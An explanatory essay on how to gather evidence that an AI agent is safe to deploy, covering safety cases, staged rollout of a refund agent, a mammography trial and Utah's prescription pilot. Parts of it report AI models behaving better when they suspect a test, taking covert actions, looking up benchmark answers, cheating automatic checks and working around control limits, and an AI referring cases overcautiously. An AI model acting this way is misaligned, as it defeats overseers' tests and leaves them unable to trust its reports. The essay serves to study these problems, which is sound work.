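Most software behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but an AI model may detect a test and behave differently. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from its user. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that it took fewer covert actions when it treated the situation as a test. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. OpenAI has since replaced o3, but there is little reason to expect more capable models to be worse at detecting tests.

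Suppose a model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only a tenth of the trials are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so 3,000 clean trials count as 300 and put its failure rate below 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises every test, no number of clean trials can show how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

Small details can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Princeton University found that the folder path of files it gave agents on the GAIA benchmark contained the benchmark's name, which it has since removed. Models can also mistake real systems for part of a simulation, as Anthropic's models did with the systems of three organisations. An agent that thinks nothing is at stake may be less careful with real systems than a tester would expect.

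### Faulty tests and leaked answers

A test can also be wrong about an agent that behaves normally. A Princeton University team reports that safety and predictability scores improved for almost every agent once they dropped the 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks that had errors. If the scoring wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, even a perfect agent will seem to fail once in 50 tasks, and nobody could show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 without checking each reported failure by hand.

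Agents tested on the GAIA benchmark could look up the answers, which were in files they could open and in copies of the benchmark online. A Princeton University team found many cases of agents going straight to the online copies. The team removed the answers from the files and blocked the common websites that carried them. It also found faults that had made agents look worse than they were. For example, missing software had made them fail every question that came with an Excel spreadsheet.

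Testers who catch an agent cheating still have to decide how to score the run. METR's June 2026 estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The higher figure is about 25 times the lower, which is equal to about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate.

How to score cheating depends on what the result is for. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its capability. That would be a serious error for a government that wants to know whether the model could break into a computer network. But an employer who asked for working software should count the run as a failure if the software only fools the automatic checks, whatever the model could have done.

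## What a case for deployment would have to contain

Tests alone can rarely show that an agent is safe enough to deploy, so a company has to combine them with other evidence, such as proof that the agent can't spend more than a set amount. A safety case sets out how all this evidence supports a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires the argument to show that a system is safe enough to deploy "in a given way". An airline might therefore make a safety case for letting its agent approve small refunds, but not for the agent in general.

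The case needs a claim about that use, an argument for the claim, evidence for each step of the argument and a list of conditions under which the case lapses. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could build one. It focuses on catastrophes, but its method also suits smaller harms. The developer describes the whole system, including its human reviewers and ordinary software, and lists the outcomes it must prevent. The developer then defends its assumptions about the setting, such as that customers will obey the terms of service. Finally, it divides the system into parts and works out how each could cause one of those outcomes, alone or in combination with others. A developer who considered only single agents would have missed what happened at Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents shared their discoveries.

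A safety case covers a fixed period, and the developer needs a new assessment to extend it. Clymer and colleagues want outside auditors to keep checking the case during that period and regulators to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. For example, a customer might find a way to talk the agent out of its rules.

The developer writes the case and usually wants to deploy the system, so the case may leave out dangers that assessors fail to notice. Charles Haddon-Cave raised a similar concern after investigating the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system and that regulators hear both sides, as in a trial.

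### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments for an AI system's safety into four kinds, which they compare to reasons for thinking that a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | The AI system | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | is an infant | could not do the harm even without restrictions | A more capable model, or better tools for the same one |
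| Control | is in jail | could do the harm, but limits and monitoring prevent it | A way around the limits |
| Trustworthiness | does not steal | could do the harm, but reliably behaves as intended | A situation unlike those in the tests |
| Deference | is no threat, according to the head of a security firm | is safe, according to a trusted AI adviser | An adviser that is wrong or dishonest |

The inability argument reverses step 1 of the original argument, in which critics treat AI's shortfall from human intelligence as a reason not to deploy it. For some harms, that shortfall makes a system safe. For example, a chatbot that can't plan a cyberattack doesn't need safeguards to stop it from planning one.

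To make this argument, a team of testers lists the ways a system could cause harm and designs safe tasks that require the same skills. The testers then train the system on those tasks, in case it is hiding an ability or nobody has found the right instructions. For the argument to hold, the system must still fail by a comfortable margin after this training. One success in many tries is enough to show the ability, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the share of tasks the system solves at least once in k tries.

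This argument stops working as AI improves. Clymer and colleagues expect any system that could automate half of all mental work, weighted by economic value, to have some dangerous abilities. They wrote in March 2024 that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing the catastrophes they had in mind. Two years later, Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network, and soon afterward OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. The developers can no longer claim that these models are unable to hack.

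A developer can then turn to control, but a more capable agent is better at finding ways around the limits placed on it. The safety case therefore has to rely more and more on evidence that the agent behaves in a trustworthy way. This evidence is the hardest to obtain because real use may differ from the tests, a rare input may trigger behaviour that no test revealed, and a model may behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues think that ruling out this last possibility will probably require fundamental research advances. A company's newest model could therefore be more accurate than its last one but harder to prove safe.

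### A refund agent in four stages

A company planning a modest use can rely mostly on control. Suppose an airline wants an agent to handle refund requests. The airline can't argue that the agent is unable to do harm, because any agent that can issue a refund can issue a wrong one. The numbers in this example are invented, except for the statistics calculated from them.

The airline claims that the agent can safely approve refunds of up to $200 without review. It predicts that fewer than 1 in 100 of the agent's decisions will be wrong, and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 will be serious errors, such as paying the wrong person or revealing a passenger's details to a stranger. The agent may approve a request or pass it to an employee, but may never refuse one, so if it is too cautious, the passenger waits longer but loses no money. Ordinary software turns the agent off on days when the airline cancels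 more than 5% of its flights, because many unusual requests are likely to arrive at once then.

| Stage | Decisions by the agent | Needed to go on | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on past requests | 1,000 | No serious errors, at most 10 others, and no more than 40% of requests passed to staff | A serious error or an 11th other error |
| Silent running beside staff | 3,000 | No serious errors and at most 20 others | A serious error or a 21st other error |
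| Reviewed use | 3,400 | The same, and reviewers catch 90% of 200 planted errors | The same, or reviewers fall below 90% |
| Unreviewed use, capped at $200 a refund and $30,000 a day | No fixed number; staff audit one in ten at random | A new assessment every six months | A serious error, a day that reaches the cap, or more than 15 errors in 1,000 audits |

The limit on passing requests to staff rules out an agent that avoids errors by deciding almost nothing. For the same reason, only requests the agent decides count towards the totals.

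During silent running, the agent decides on live requests, but its decisions only go into a file while employees do the real work. When the agent and an employee disagree, a second employee judges the case without knowing who gave which answer. Staff also check a sample of the cases where the agent and employee agree, since both can be wrong. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 decisions without a serious error support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent makes fewer than 1 serious error per 1,000 decisions. To support a claim of fewer than 1 other error per 100 decisions with the same confidence, the agent can make at most 20 such errors in 3,000.

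Silent running doesn't test conversation. Passengers may answer the agent differently than they would an employee, or try to talk it into a larger refund, as Claudius's customers did. In the reviewed stage, the agent deals with passengers itself, but an employee approves each payment. This stage needs more decisions because reviewers miss some errors. If they catch 90%, then 3,400 decisions provide about as much evidence as 3,060 perfectly checked ones. The planted errors measure the catch rate, and software blocks any planted error that a reviewer approves.

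The final stage has a looser rule because chance alone will sometimes produce a bad run. An agent with a 1% error rate would exceed the limit of 15 errors in about 5% of sets of 1,000 audits. An agent with a 2% error rate would exceed it in about 84% of sets, and one with a 3% error rate would almost always exceed it.

The earlier rules are so strict that an agent that makes a serious error once in 10,000 decisions has only about an even chance of passing the first three stages. An airline that repairs the agent and tries again needs new cases, because the agent's designers have now seen the old ones. It should also limit the number of attempts, since each gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck. The airline could need fewer decisions by pooling the results of all the stages, but it would then be assuming that old requests, silent decisions and real conversations are alike, which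 the stages are meant to check.

If the airline gets 500 requests a day and the agent decides 300 of them, silent running and reviewed use together take about three weeks. An airline with 20 requests a day would need about a year and a half. By then, its supplier would probably have replaced the model. A small company may have to keep human review, set tighter caps or rely on evidence from others.

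If the model changes, the airline must repeat the first three stages, because the old results describe a different agent. It doesn't need to prove the spending caps again if ordinary software enforces them and the new model has no additional access. After a small change to the agent's instructions, the airline might repeat only the offline tests and silent running. A new refund policy changes the right answers, so staff must correct the test cases before using them again. The airline also needs a contract that forbids its supplier from changing the model without notice, because otherwise it may not know that it has to repeat the stages.

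Even an agent that passes every stage could cause harm that the caps don't cover, because they limit only what it pays. Air Canada, for example, had to pay damages because of a promise its chatbot made. The first three stages also don't show what happens once fraudsters have had months to study the agent's habits.

### Aviation's analysis and medicine's trials

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would be far too strict for refunds, and even aviation doesn't apply it to every fault. The industry's risk matrix, which Clymer and colleagues reproduce, has five levels of severity and five of likelihood, and the worse an outcome is, the rarer it has to be. The refund agent has two limits for the same reason.

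Since nobody can fly billions of test hours, engineers also analyse how each part of a system could fail and what would happen if it did. This works less well for an AI model, because nobody can identify the part that decides whether a passenger qualifies for a refund and list the ways it could break. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power. Meeting aviation's target with a model in control would therefore require either a much better understanding of models or a conventional safety system that works even when the model fails.

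Medicine relies more on comparison. MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

The main outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings either because radiologists missed them or because they are new. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). Ordinary screening caught 73.8% of cancers, and screening with AI caught a significantly larger share, according to epocrates. Both methods correctly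 cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased cancer detection by 29% (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026).

The researchers concluded that AI-supported screening was "non-inferior" on interval cancers, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin they had chosen in advance. The trial didn't establish a reduction, although Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes the result as a 12% reduction. The rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Chance could account for that difference, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial is still much better evidence than a benchmark score, because it compared AI-supported screening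 with the care women would otherwise have received and recorded what happened to them.

MASAI tested AI as an aid to radiologists, at least one of whom read every mammogram, so its results would not justify letting the AI clear women on its own. The trial also took years. The first results appeared in 2023, but those on interval cancers did not appear until 2026 because missed cancers take time to become apparent. A company that replaces its model every few months could not run such a trial on each version.

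### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah chose to gather evidence on a medical AI while patients were already using it. In January 2026 it began a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The AI may renew 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It may not prescribe anything new, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it passes complex cases to a doctor.

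The state planned three phases, each with less human review than the last, although published accounts differ on the numbers. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors checking the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Fortune (2026) reports checks on the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, then on 10% of later cases.

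The system's founders hoped tens of thousands of patients would use it in the first year, so either number is small. If doctors checked 250 renewals and found no harmful errors, they could conclude only that the harmful error rate was below about 1.2%. At that rate, 20,000 unreviewed renewals could still include about 240 harmful errors.

The early results also show why reviewed use has to follow offline tests. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that, in Doctronic's data from before the launch, its AI agreed with doctors in more than 99% of cases. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the pilot's first five months, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory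 results. The 99% and 91% figures may come from different methods, so the AI did not necessarily get worse.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher figure of 97%, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, so this review could only raise the figure. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Agreement with a doctor is weaker evidence than MASAI's count of cancers, because it doesn't show how patients fared.

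The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could adjust the system to approve more, though the state was in less of a hurry to do so. The adjusted system would be a new version, so the earlier results would no longer fully apply.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months, the pilot was still in its first phase, and a doctor was authorising every renewal.

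In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which learned of the pilot only after it had started, asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical judgment about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. This is a version of the objection that AI will miss what nobody told it to look for. The state replied that doctors were still reviewing every recommendation. That answers the board's objection for the first phase, but not for the later ones. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warned that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injured patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted system without the scrutiny it faced at first. By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) was describing pilots by three other companies.

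### What developers and governments require

OpenAI proposed safety cases for part of its own work on 29 September 2026, the day after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer would write one before each major reinforcement learning run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review it, any of whom could veto the run, and that a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the developer would keep records that agents can't alter and track how often models recognise that they are being tested.

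OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". Its guidelines covered only training, so a model could satisfy them and still be unsafe to release. The managers with vetoes would also be OpenAI employees. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was not sure the measures would be enough, but thought carrying them out fully would be a great improvement.

By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies mostly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's behaviour, and more on alignment and product controls as access to the model widens. The release is staged, like the airline's, and shifts from control towards trustworthiness, as Clymer and colleagues expected. A committee of the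 OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions.

Outside evaluators could make such decisions less dependent on the company's word. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to having outside evaluators work inside it, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see evidence that other outsiders can't, but the public may still have to take the evaluators' word for it, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's October assessment. Access also doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a release.

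The EU's AI Act will require more of developers whose systems are for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. These systems will need an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and will have to perform consistently throughout their life. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act sets no general pass mark, so a developer can comply without showing any particular failure rate. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, developers assess their own compliance. An airline's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

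Illinois has gone further on outside checks with a law, signed in July 2026, that requires the largest AI developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that California and New York have no equivalent, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act. The act requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so a developer could pass by following a weak one. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national rules based on what models can do.

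None of these measures settles how much risk is acceptable. The airline can choose its own limit for refunds because it pays for most of the mistakes. Utah's patients bear the risk of a bad renewal, but a state office and a company agreed on the terms. For the most powerful models, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed that developers prove their safeguards work each time a model passes a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want society to decide how far AI may exceed human abilities but did not say who would enforce the limits. They are worried about AI that far exceeds human intelligence, whereas the original argument is that AI should not be used until it reaches that level.

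If each developer chooses its own limit, the combined risk can also reach a level nobody agreed to. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during one period of deployment. If ten developers each ran a system at that level for ten periods, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%, even though every developer had kept to its limit.
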